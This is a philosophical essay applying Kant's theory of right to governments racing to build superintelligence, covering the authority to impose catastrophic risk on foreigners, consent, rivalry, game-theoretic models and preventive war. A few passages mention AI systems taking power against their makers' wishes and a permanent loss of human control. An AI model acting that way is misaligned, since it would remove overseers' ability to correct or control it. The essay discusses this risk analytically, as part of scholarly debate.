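On Kant's view, the agreement between A and B in Case 3 has no more authority over outsiders than A's decision alone. He noted in §14 that a will of two parties, if it is still a particular will, is also unilateral (6:263). If you and I agree that a field is mine, you have to keep off it, but our agreement does not bind a third farmer who took no part in it. Adding parties does not change this as long as someone is left out, so a treaty among 192 states would still be a particular will in relation to the 193rd.

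Kant also required that the parties' wills be united necessarily and not by chance. Ripstein illustrates the difference with the example of private associations whose members follow common rules and even have ways of settling disputes. The members may feel bound, but each can leave when its purposes change, and nobody is entitled to hold it to the rules. He thinks Kant saw alliances between states the same way. The agreement in Case 3 is an association of this kind unless A and B also set up a court or legislature over themselves.

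A and B need nobody's permission to promise each other that they will take fewer risks, just as two farmers can agree to stop burning stubble without asking the village. But the agreement still lets them expose 6.46 billion people who did not sign it to a 1% risk of catastrophe, and they need authority for that. The need would be even clearer if they also forbade other countries to build comparable systems. They would then be putting strangers under a new obligation, and the argument about the field would apply unchanged.

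### Three defects and how much each one matters

Interpreters usually find three separate defects in Kant's state of nature, and Ripstein gives the best-known version. The first is one-sided choice, since, as just described, a person cannot put others under new obligations by deciding to. The second is a lack of assurance, which would remain even if everyone knew whose field was whose. If nothing assures me that you will leave my field alone, I have no enforceable duty to leave yours alone, because by doing so I would be letting you treat what is mine as available for your purposes. The third is indeterminacy, which the two honest farmers faced over their boundary, because general rules do not specify how they apply in every case. A legislature answers one-sided choice, an executive provides assurance, and a court settles what the rules mean in a particular case.

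Ripstein treats one-sided choice, lack of assurance and indeterminacy as independent problems, but gives priority to one-sided choice because courts and police need a law to authorise them before they can solve anything. He thinks that one-sided choice and lack of assurance affect only the rights that people acquire, such as property and contracts. You did nothing to acquire the right to your own body, so it never put anyone under a new obligation, and you are never parted from your body, so you can defend it simply by keeping others away. Only indeterminacy affects this right, and Ripstein's example is close to a case of risk. In it, I startle you with a shout while you are standing at the edge of a cliff, but I don't touch you. He points out that counting the molecules my shout pushed towards you will not settle whether I wronged you.

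Japa Pallikkathayil gives indeterminacy more weight. In *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010) she argues that the content of many moral duties, including duties concerning other people's bodies, depends on actual political decisions. If she is right, how much bodily safety A owes a Kenyan may not be fully settled until an institution that covers both of them decides it. This matters a good deal for AI, which threatens people's lives more than their fields.

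Other readers doubt the three-defect reading as a whole. Lorenzo Elijah (2025) argues in *Kantian-Republicanism*, an Oxford thesis, that it faces an objection it cannot answer and that a single defect better explains the duty to form a state. Sharon Byrd, according to Hanish (2019), denied that one-sided claims or indeterminacy made property rights unstable. She held that people already have these rights in the state of nature and that the state exists only to secure them. Ralf Bader, in *Kant and the Problem of Assurance*, likewise derives the duty to form a state from the lack of assurance that others will respect one's rights. On either view, the woman in Nairobi lacks security against A, and Kant offers much less support for asking who should set the acceptable level of risk.

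### From fields to training runs

The argument about the field does not transfer directly to AI. Ripstein, answering examples from the philosopher John Simmons, distinguishes changing someone's situation from changing her obligations. If I buy a rare stamp that you were saving up for, I dash your hopes, but you have to leave the stamp alone just as you did when its last owner had it. If I lead a party of children along the path where you walk for solitude, I spoil your morning without ordering you to do anything. A's programme resembles the stamp purchase in this respect. It worsens the prospects of the woman in Nairobi but leaves her obligations unchanged, since she already had to keep her hands off A's data centres before it began.

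Kant's argument protects her from a fence but not from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, even though the fence is a trivial burden by comparison, because the argument depends on whether she is put under an obligation, not on the size of the burden. Imposing an obligation requires authority even when complying with it is no burden at all. A better bakery that takes your customers needs no authority, however heavy your loss, because it puts you under no obligation.

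A more promising argument starts from indeterminacy. Equal freedom requires a common standard of care but does not determine how much risk that standard allows. Ripstein's comment on ordinary negligence explains why A cannot set the standard alone. If I could escape liability by doing my best, your right would depend on my abilities and opinions. A government that calculates a 1% risk, finds it acceptable and goes ahead has made its own opinion the standard for how safe everyone else must be. Only an authority over both A and the people it endangers could set the standard, so this argument also leads to an omnilateral will, but without relying on any claim about property.

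A's scientists may well understand the danger better than anyone in Nairobi does, but that does not give A the authority to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy, as Rost recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether superintelligent systems could ever govern legitimately. Experts can judge how likely a catastrophe is and what would reduce the chance of one. But how much of that danger strangers should bear depends on what A and the strangers owe each other, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody the right to decide that for them.

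*Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes the bolder argument that rights must be democratic from the start or they are not rights at all. On the usual reading, people have rights first, and democratic institutions come later to stabilise them. If the post is right, A would have no right to run the risk, since outsiders had no share in making that right. But the woman would seem to have no right against A either, because no democratic law covers them both. A foreigner is probably better off with the usual reading, on which she has a right to her own body whatever institutions exist.

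### What can be said against this route

Suppose Kenya demands that A shut the programme down. If A is at fault for acting on its own view of how much risk is acceptable, so is Kenya, which would accept a risk of zero or close to it. A rule that no state may endanger foreigners until all have agreed on a standard would give every state a veto over every other state's power stations, dams and virus laboratories. Everyone would then be subject to everyone else's choice, which is the reason Ripstein gives for not requiring universal consent to property. This objection is the most serious difficulty for the argument because it rests on Kant's own idea of freedom.

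Ripstein also objects that the right to one's body can be indeterminate without being provisional, and that it could not by itself create a duty to form a state. He argues that if nobody could acquire anything, nobody would have standing to force anyone else into a civil condition. He adds that, for nations, Kant derived from similar considerations only a duty to bring disputes before a court. So even if the argument from indeterminacy succeeds, it may support only a court that judges A's conduct afterwards. A legislature that gives permission beforehand would need a further argument. And if Ripstein is right that people have no right to the security of their bodies and property, a court may have nothing to judge until someone is hurt.

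The technical objection is easier to answer. People in Kenya and A already own things, trade and make contracts across the border, and a catastrophe would destroy houses as well as lives. Their acquired rights therefore oblige them to enter some common legal condition anyway. Ripstein himself says that once a state enforces acquired rights, it must bring people's rights over their bodies under the same law, since otherwise each person could resist the state whenever it seemed right to her.

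A court that sits after the event works well enough for ordinary accidents. Ripstein says that in disputes about self-defence, a later verdict can make people's rights consistent "at the level of repair", although it could not always guide them when they acted. But no verdict could repair a catastrophe that kills 820 million people, and the worst catastrophes would leave no court to give one. The standard for dangers of this size therefore has to be set beforehand. This extends Ripstein's point, which he did not apply to risk, but the extension seems fair.

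The objection about vetoes is harder to answer. A can say that a pause also has victims if A's systems would have found cures for diseases that now kill people. Kant's theory can still distinguish pausing from going ahead, because he allowed people to hold things provisionally in anticipation of a civil condition (6:257). A pause leaves the question open for a common authority to decide later, whereas going ahead could cause an irreversible catastrophe that settles it for good before any such authority exists. This difference helps Kenya's case against the gravest dangers but does little against a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive. The argument from indeterminacy therefore supports the conclusion that A owes foreigners a shared way of settling the standard, but does not establish that A must halt all risky work until one exists.

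### What a vote at home can do

Kant discussed the authority to expose people to danger in §55 of the Doctrine of Right, which asks by what right a state sends its own subjects to war (6:344–46). He held that a state may direct citizens into dangerous service only if they freely assent, through their representatives, to waging war in general and to each particular declaration of war. Their assent is required because they share in making the law. Kant rejected a different justification, which he suspected monarchs of half believing. A farmer may use up his potatoes and slaughter his livestock because there would be far fewer of them without his work. A sovereign might reason that most of his subjects would not exist without his government, and so lead them to war as if to a hunt. Kant accepted this reasoning for crops and livestock but not for citizens.

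If dangerous AI work is enough like war for the rule to apply, Case 1 fails even with respect to A's own people, because the officials never asked them. Case 2 comes closer but may still fall short. Its licensing statute resembles assent to war in general, but the rule also requires assent to each declaration of war. The equivalent for AI would be a separate vote before each training run that carried a serious chance of catastrophe, and the statute leaves those decisions to regulators.

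In *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant also expected consent to make governments more careful, because citizens who must fight, pay and repair the damage themselves will hesitate to vote for a war (8:350–51). This would partly hold for AI, since each voter in A runs the same one-in-a-thousand risk of death as the woman in Nairobi and has the same personal reason to hesitate. But unlike her, the voter also gets a share in A's lead over its rivals.

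Nothing in §55 extends the vote to foreigners. Kant did not ask a state at war to seek the assent of the enemy's population, so a foreigner cannot simply claim the rule that protects A's citizens. She can, however, use his explanation of why a vote gives authority. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant wrote that people can never act unjustly towards themselves, whereas another person's will cannot decide anything for them without injustice (8:294–95). On Elijah's interpretation, Kant took from Hobbes the idea that the state is its people's agent, so its decisions count as theirs. A's legislature is the agent of A's people, and its vote, however fair, does not make its decision a decision by Kenyans. Elijah doubts Kant's account of how people appoint this agent, because it relies on a kind of consent outside ordinary experience, and he wants to replace it with popular control, which people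 abroad also lack over A.

Kant did not think everyone under a law needed a vote on it. He denied the vote to women, servants, shop assistants and labourers, but still held that the law bound and protected them. A could say that it treats foreigners the same way, because its safety rules protect them even though they have no say in those rules. Rejecting Kant's exclusions, as almost everyone now does, strengthens the foreigner's case, but the comparison is weak even on his terms. A servant in Königsberg lived under the same public law as her neighbour and could bring him before the same courts. The woman in Nairobi has no comparable protection under A's statute unless A chooses to include it, and A could repeal that provision the following year.

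### Actual consent, possible consent and "public buy-in"

Even if foreigners have not consented to a risk, a government might argue that they would, or at least could. Kant's theory gives this argument some support. He called the original contract, by which a people unites under law, an idea of reason and denied that it had ever happened. It obliges lawmakers to make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to, and Kant held that a law can pass this test even if the people would probably refuse it when asked (8:297).

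Kant's examples show how permissive the test is. A law that makes one class hereditary rulers fails the test because a whole people could not agree to it. A war tax levied proportionally on everyone passes, even if the taxpayers think the war is unnecessary, because the war could be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. The same tax fails if it burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class.

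Kant's test is for a legislator that already has authority. It does not confer authority on anyone who drafts an acceptable rule. If it did, I could tax my neighbours as long as the tax was fair. A therefore cannot show that its programme is rightful just by arguing that humanity could agree to a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for better medicine. Ripstein similarly argues that even when a bargain would leave everyone better off, no private person may force another into it unless she actually agreed, even if she would have.

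Case 1 would probably fail the test anyway, because everyone bears the danger and only A keeps the decisive lead. That is at least as unequal as the war tax with exemptions, since A's lead is over the same people whose agreement it has to imagine. In Case 3, two states share the advantage, and everyone else is in much the same position as in Case 1. A programme that benefited all countries might well pass, although somebody would still need authority to run it.

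Some critics of the AI race ask for more literal consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. Rost puts the number of signatories at over 133,000, or about one person in 62,000. The signatories have no more authority over the rest of humanity than A has. They do not need such authority to ask for a ban, but a government would need it to impose one on other countries.

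The statement's condition is stricter than Kant's test in one way, because it requires actual public support, and a law can pass Kant's test without any. It is looser in other ways. It does not specify whose public has to support the work or by what majority, so on one reading an enthusiastic American electorate would be enough. It also does not require an institution through which the public decides, whereas Kant wanted a will that makes law, not just favourable opinion. People might support superintelligence in a year of good news and oppose it after an accident, and a company could still claim to have had public buy-in when it started.

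Rost also mentions researchers who hold that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition. If that means the consent of each person, any one of 8.2 billion people could stop the work. Kant did not require unanimity even within a single country. He thought that no large people could be expected to agree unanimously on its laws, and that the votes of a majority of representatives would have to do, but that everyone has to accept the principle of deciding by majority (8:296). Applied to AI, this would allow a common authority to permit a risk that the woman in Nairobi had voted against, provided that she belonged to it on the same terms as everyone else. No such authority exists, and how to build one is a separate problem.

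### Whether humanity could gamble with its own existence

Even an authority that included everyone would have limits on what it could decide. Kant held that a legislator may not impose on a people what the people could not impose on itself (8:304). His example is a law that makes a church's doctrines and outward forms permanent. No people could rightfully adopt such a law, and an original contract that contained one would be void, because the law would prevent the people's descendants from advancing in religious understanding or correcting old mistakes.

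Kant's example of a law that fixes church doctrine forever fits a permanent loss of human control over AI better than it fits extinction. If machines that nobody could correct governed the world, later generations would have to live with a mistake they could not undo, much like believers under that law. Extinction would leave no later generations to hold back. But Kant's stated reason for rejecting such a law was that it conflicts with the purpose of mankind, and ending mankind would conflict with that purpose more thoroughly. That reason, however, fits awkwardly into a theory of right that is meant to let people choose their own purposes.

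In the same essay, Kant argues more narrowly that nobody can give up all his rights by contract, because he would lose the right to make contracts and so cancel the one he had just made (8:292). By the same reasoning, if humanity voted for its own extinction, it would be voting to destroy the will that gave the vote its authority.

In practice people would vote only for some chance of extinction, and Kant let people accept a chance of death. Citizens may vote for a war in which many of them will die. In the Doctrine of Virtue he asked whether a person may be inoculated against smallpox, a procedure that then killed perhaps one or two in every hundred, and he left the question open (6:424). He also imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He did not object to the dissolution itself (6:333), although the islanders survive it and can join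 other societies. Capps and Rivers read Kant's constitution as largely procedural. On their reading, the innate right to freedom generally gives no ground for reviewing the substance of legislation, except in rare cases of egregious injustice against persons. They are not writing about extinction, but their reading leaves room for a united humanity to accept a small risk of it.

In each of the three cases, the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. The survivors could still legislate, so the limit at 8:304 hardly affects these cases, though it matters if the danger is extinction.

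Kant's examples suggest that the reason for taking such a risk would matter. The war tax passed his test because the war might be unavoidable, and a patient accepts inoculation to stay alive. A united humanity could reason the same way about an AI system that carried a 1% risk of extinction if the system was its best defence against something worse, such as an engineered plague. That risk would be much harder to defend for the sake of faster economic growth. In Case 1, A seeks a decisive lead over its rivals, a purpose humanity as a whole could not adopt because it has no rivals.

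## Whether rivalry between states excuses taking the risk

State A has rivals, and its government will say that the rivalry changes what it may do. If A slows down, B may build the same technology first and use it to dominate A, and no court or police force has authority over both states to prevent that. Kant's own passages on lawless conditions provide much of this defence, and they are harsher than his reputation as a philosopher of peace suggests.

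### The best defence of the racing state

In §42 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant held that if others have given someone no assurance that they will respect what is his, he does not have to wait until they have hurt him (6:307). B has given A no such assurance. Everyone knows from his own case how much people like to be masters over others, so A does not have to trust B. Kant also held that parties in a lawless condition do each other no wrong, and in §54 he extended this view to states (6:344). Each state judges its own case, so A may act on its own estimate of what B is planning.

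A's government can also claim to be defending freedom, which matters more to Kant than wealth or prestige. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), supporters of racing fear that a rival will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. If B gained such dominance, A's citizens would be subject to B's will, and therefore unfree in Kant's sense even if B treated them well.

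The best-known recent case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argues that a lead makes the technology safer. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

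A's strongest Kantian case is the argument about safety, which treats the race as a way to bring A and B under common laws. Kant allows people in a state of nature to force one another into a civil condition (6:312), so A could say that it wants the lead in order to force B into one.

Kant did not extend this permission to states. He argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that a state already has its own legal constitution, so other states may not force it into a wider one that suits their ideas of right (8:355–56). A safety regime that A imposed on a defeated B would bind B by A's unilateral will, however sensible its rules. Rendall and colleagues also have practical doubts. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses and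 would care enough about safety to build the safety regime. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

### Why the defence works only against rivals

Kant held that states in a lawless condition do each other no wrong only insofar as neither wants anything better, and he immediately added that neighbouring states must leave that condition.

Kant illustrates the formal wrong of staying in the state of nature with an example in a footnote to §42 (6:308). An army promises the garrison of a besieged fortress safe passage, then mistreats the soldiers as they march out. That army cannot complain if its opponent later plays the same trick. But both sides do wrong in the highest degree, because they take all validity away from the concept of right and hand everything over to violence.

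If A and B are both racing and neither wants to stop, neither can therefore accuse the other of wronging it. But this does not give A a right to race, and it does not answer a complaint from Kenya. Kant held that feuding parties do each other no wrong because whatever holds for one holds for the other, as if they had agreed to it, and Kenya is not in the feud. A could object that Kenya has given it no assurance either, but Kenya has no programme that could dominate A, and endangering Kenyans does nothing to protect A from B.

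A might still plead necessity, and Kant discussed a case much like its own. A shipwrecked man saves his own life by pushing another man off a plank. The other man has done nothing to threaten him, so this is not self-defence. Kant thought no penal law could deter the act, since the threat of execution is weaker than the certainty of drowning. He concluded that the man was still guilty but that a court could not punish him (6:235–36).

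If B were about to dominate A, A's officials might have this kind of excuse for endangering Kenyans, but they would still have no right to do it. Their excuse would also be weaker than the shipwrecked man's, because he is certain to die while they fear that their country may lose its independence, and because a penalty announced in advance might well deter them.

### What A may do in the meantime

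Kant allowed states to defend themselves before a common law existed. In §61 he described the rights of nations, and whatever states acquire or keep by war, as provisional until states join in a universal association (6:350). A provisional right lets A keep and defend what it has. A may guard its data centres, stop B from stealing its models and keep using the systems it already runs. But the right depends on A working towards a common law, because A holds these things only in anticipation of one.

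The six preliminary articles of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, the prohibitions that Kant thought had to come before a lasting peace (8:347), show more clearly how much delay this allows. States must obey three of them immediately: the bans on peace treaties with secret reservations, on forcible interference in another state's constitution, and on hostilities that destroy trust. The rest allow some delay, including the ban on standing armies, which states should abolish gradually. A state may delay only when haste would defeat the rule's purpose, and it may not postpone compliance forever, as Kant says the emperor Augustus did with his promises.

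Kant also limited one of these permissions to what a state already holds. A state that has acquired another by inheritance or purchase may keep it for a time, but no state may acquire another this way in future. If we extend this distinction to AI, A may keep its present systems for now but needs some other justification for building a far more powerful one.

Kant's definition of legal equality suggests a test of whether a state is sincerely working towards common law, though he did not list what would show this. Nobody can legally bind another person without submitting to a law under which that person could bind him in the same way (8:350). By this standard, A should offer B only limits that it would accept for itself, and open its data centres to the same kind of inspection it wants to make of B's. The offer would have to be specific enough for B to accept, such as a cap on the computing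 power either may use to train a model. While B considered it, A would have to refrain from the training runs it proposed to ban. If A signed an agreement while continuing a hidden programme, it would be making the kind of secret reservation that Kant prohibited with immediate effect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which reveals whether the parties are complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. They concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on AI. A could therefore sincerely want a common law and still be unable to say how it would be enforced, so this inability is poor evidence of bad faith. Refusing even to discuss inspections would be stronger evidence.

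Sharing safety research is good evidence that a state wants to reduce danger, but weaker evidence that it is working towards common law. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues similarly recommend sharing solutions to alignment. Doing so could save everyone's lives, but A could share every result it had and still insist on deciding alone how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

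### Kant's limits on means

Kant also limited the means that states may use against each other before they have a common law. Most of these limits concern war, whereas A and B are at peace. According to *Kant on International Law and Armed Conflict* (1998), some readers accuse him of glorifying war and others attribute to him "an extreme pacifism". The best way to judge whether a limit applies in peacetime is therefore by the reason he gave for it.

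Kant holds that states at war may not use assassins or poisoners, break the terms of a surrender or incite treason in the enemy's country (8:346). Section 57 also forbids spreading false reports (6:347). He objected that these practices destroy the trust that a later peace requires, and he expected them to continue after the war. His objection applies at least as strongly in peacetime, and would forbid A to bribe B's engineers into treason or use AI to flood B with fabricated news.

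Training a powerful model at home is not a practice of this kind, but secrecy about it is harder to classify. States have always kept military secrets, and Kant's articles do not forbid that. But if B discovered that A had secretly been building the means to dominate it, B would have little reason to trust A's later promises.

Kant prohibited wars of extermination, and any means that would lead to them, because both sides could perish, and all right with them, leaving peace "only over the great graveyard of humanity" (8:347). His reason also applies to human extinction through AI, since nobody would be left to have rights. But he had in mind means that inevitably lead to extermination. A 1% risk does not make extermination inevitable, and the catastrophe in the three cases would leave nine-tenths of humanity alive.

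The ban comes closer to applying if several states take much larger risks. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems worse. If five powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 41%.

**Threatening power.** In §57 Kant also ruled out wars of subjugation. The right of nations allows states to fight to keep what belongs to them, but not to acquire power that threatens others (6:347). It would be odd if a state could seek such power in peacetime when it may not do so even in war. The limit cannot cover every gain in power, since economic growth also makes a country stronger and Kant did not object to trade. It more plausibly covers power that a state seeks so that it can dominate others, which is what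 A wants in Case 1. This limit applies more directly than any of Kant's others to a race for superintelligence, but it would not cover a state that developed AI for its hospitals and became stronger as a side effect.

Kant considered standing armies a danger in peacetime (8:345). He argued that an army always ready to fight threatens other states, which leads them to enlarge their own armies without limit. Eventually the cost of peace becomes more oppressive than a short war, and a state attacks to end the burden. An AI race could escalate in the same way, but the burden might never become oppressive, because companies can earn money from AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a more likely route to war, in which a state attacks because it fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. They also see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since governments may not believe in superintelligence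 until it is close, and the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

AI is in some ways more like money than like an army, since it has many peaceful uses and can also strengthen almost every part of a state's military. Kant thought that a hoard of treasure would provoke other states to attack first if its size were not so hard to judge. By this reasoning, AI should be less provocative than an army, because outsiders cannot easily measure it either. Rendall and colleagues conclude the opposite. Since nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, two states may disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. This view seems more plausible when a government has announced that it wants dominance, because a rival that cannot measure the programme will tend to assume the worst.

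Kant did not object to citizens training with weapons from time to time to protect their country. AI that finds and repairs flaws in a country's own software might be comparable. Rendall and colleagues mention several writers who want to steer development towards systems that favour defenders, but think more research is needed on whether this is possible.

### Whether rivals would race anyway

A's defence assumes that B will race whatever A does. The available evidence does not show that China would. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think much of the lobbying behind the story of a race comes from technology companies, which have privileged information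 and an interest in competitive policies.

There is some evidence on the other side. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The roadmap shows that the ambition exists in China, though it is a company's plan and not government policy.

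Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even for a state that cared only about itself. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four, then question the second and fourth. The table shows how their arguments change what each outcome is worth to A, where a higher number is better.

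| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the column for supporters of racing, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because speed increases several dangers. Solving alignment would remove the danger that AI takes power against its makers' wishes, but a state could still misuse an obedient system, and its rival could still start a preventive war. Speed also undermines safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long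 to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the value of racing alone, because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so the leader may not stay far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

These arguments weaken the case for racing less than they seem to. In the last column, racing and holding back are worth the same to A if B holds back, but racing is worth more if B races. So if A's choice had no effect on B, any chance that B would race would give A reason to race. The case for restraint depends on A's influence over B. Suppose that B is certain to race if A does, and races with probability *q* if A holds back. Racing is then worth 1 to A and holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*), so A does better to hold back if *q* is below two-thirds.

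The two-thirds figure is illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic, partly because a state that races can persuade its rival that racing is necessary. They also note that extinction may be far worse for a state than a rival's dominance. If so, a mutual race could be worth less than 0, in which case A would do better to hold back even if B raced.

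*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed model. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Racing also makes a state faster. Under one set of assumptions, two equal states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance.

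If B pauses, A does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *P* is A's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which A does best to pause even if B races. For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds:

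| Assumptions | A pauses if B pauses | A pauses even if B races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* of 1.6 or more | *C* of 8.9 or more |
| The same with more uncertainty, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row with *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row with a 1% risk | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Under the assumptions in the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The last row uses the 1% risk from the three cases. The threshold above which a state will pause if the other does is higher than in the first row, because racing is less dangerous. The threshold above which it will pause even if the other races is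 lower, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

In the model, the leader has reason to pause at a lower value of *C* than the laggard does. If A's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning, and the other assumptions are those of the first row, A does best to pause once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever B does. B keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, A cannot claim that B forces it to race, because A itself does worse by racing than by pausing.

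The model is a limited guide to real governments. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only two states and a single decision, and they expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more states. A "pause" in their equations still ends with one state building superintelligence safely, so the model fits slow, careful development better than a lasting ban. Nobody knows what *C* is for the United States or China. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments take the danger more seriously than they used to, but part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

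The papers against racing are also not independent. Leonard Dung is an author of all three, and the game-theoretic model has two authors who work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The papers' agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between three separate groups. But their more modest claim, that a rival's race is not inevitable and that A's conduct affects it, seems sound.

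All three papers argue mainly from prudence, so they can be used to test A's excuse but not to show that A has a right to race. In the model, *C* counts only each state's own losses from a catastrophe, so a government could find racing rational while giving no weight to the 7.86 million expected deaths outside its borders. But if a pause would serve A's own interests, A's fear of B does not even excuse endangering people elsewhere.

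### What follows for Cases 1 and 2

Rivalry is a weak excuse for the secret crash programme in Case 1. A cannot agree with B on verified limits for a programme it conceals, and it cannot fairly complain that B has given no assurance about a matter A refuses to discuss. The programme also aims at a decisive lead, the kind of threatening power §57 excludes. B has no standing to object if it is running a secret programme too, but everyone else can still object.

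A would have a stronger case if it had offered B limits with mutual inspections, B had refused them, and A had good intelligence that B would have a dominant system within a year. A could then defend a programme to match B's as a way of keeping what it provisionally holds. But this would no longer be Case 1, because A would aim at parity, would probably want B to know about the programme, and would stop it once B accepted the limits. A would still have at most the shipwrecked man's excuse for exposing Kenya to the risk.

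Case 2 is easier to defend. B can read A's licensing statute and get some idea of what A's laboratories are doing from the auditors' reports, although its own inspectors would tell it more. The licences do not commit A to seeking dominance. A could also write its offer into law, so that the limits on its laboratories tighten as soon as B adopts equivalent ones. That would be much better evidence that A is working towards a common law than a speech in favour of cooperation.

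A state can also use its licensing system to help it race a rival. Companies sometimes cite rivalry as a reason for looser rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that regulating its use of copyrighted material would hurt American prospects against China. If A's legislature relaxed the audits every time B made progress, B's progress would in effect determine how much danger A imposed on Kenya. A can defend its licences as a provisional arrangement only while it keeps offering B and the countries without laboratories a law that would also bind A. If it stops, it commits the same formal wrong as in Case 1, even if its laboratories are safer.

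## What threatened states may do, and the test of publicity

Suppose that B, Kenya and forty other countries learn of A's secret programme. A has no right to run it and has at best an excuse, but this does not mean that the others may stop it by force. They would be acting on their own estimate of a danger, as A did, and a war over A's data centres could kill people who had no part in either decision. Kant considered twice within two years whether states may attack a neighbour that has grown too strong, and he gave opposite answers.

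### Two passages on prevention

In §56 of the Doctrine of Right (6:346), Kant set out when a state may go to war while no court can hear its complaint. It may fight if it believes another state has injured it, and it has a right of prevention against a state that arms first. Kant also held that a state whose power grows alarmingly through acquiring territory wrongs weaker states by its condition alone, before it has done anything to them, and that in the state of nature they may lawfully attack it. This was his basis for a right to a balance of power among neighbouring states that can affect one another.

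A crash programme like A's resembles arming, and if it succeeded it would give A the kind of superiority that Kant feared from conquest. He mentioned only territory, but he was concerned about the stronger state's power over the others. Section 56 is about domination, however, not accidents. An ally that is certain A would never attack it has no complaint under §56, even though the programme gives each of the ally's citizens a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The passage therefore helps B more than it helps most of the people at risk.

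In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant used the same Latin phrase, *potentia tremenda*, for a neighbour of formidable size (8:384). He argued that weaker states may not join in attacking such a neighbour before it has wronged them, even if they expect it to oppress others because it can. Announcing such a policy would bring on the danger sooner, because the stronger state would strike first. Their alliance would be "a feeble reed" against an opponent that knew how to divide them.

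On the next page Kant listed the tricks governments use to pass off injustice as right (8:385). One is to invent evil aims for other states, or to treat the likelihood that they will become dominant as a legal ground for undermining them while they are at peace. He called this probabilism, after the doctrine, associated with the Jesuits, that a person may act on a merely probable opinion. This criticism is a problem for any government that would bomb a laboratory because of a forecast, especially when informed forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely.

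### How interpreters deal with the conflict

The conflict reflects a larger dispute about whether Kant thought any war could be just. According to Orend's *Kant's Just War Theory* (1999), nearly every commentator who had examined the question said he did not. They had good evidence in Kant's texts. He mocked Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the leading writers on the law of war, as "sorry comforters" whom governments quote to justify their attacks (8:355), and he wrote that practical reason pronounces a veto on war (6:354). Orend thinks that these commentators rely too heavily on *Toward Perpetual Peace* and that Kant's work as a whole contains a theory of just war.

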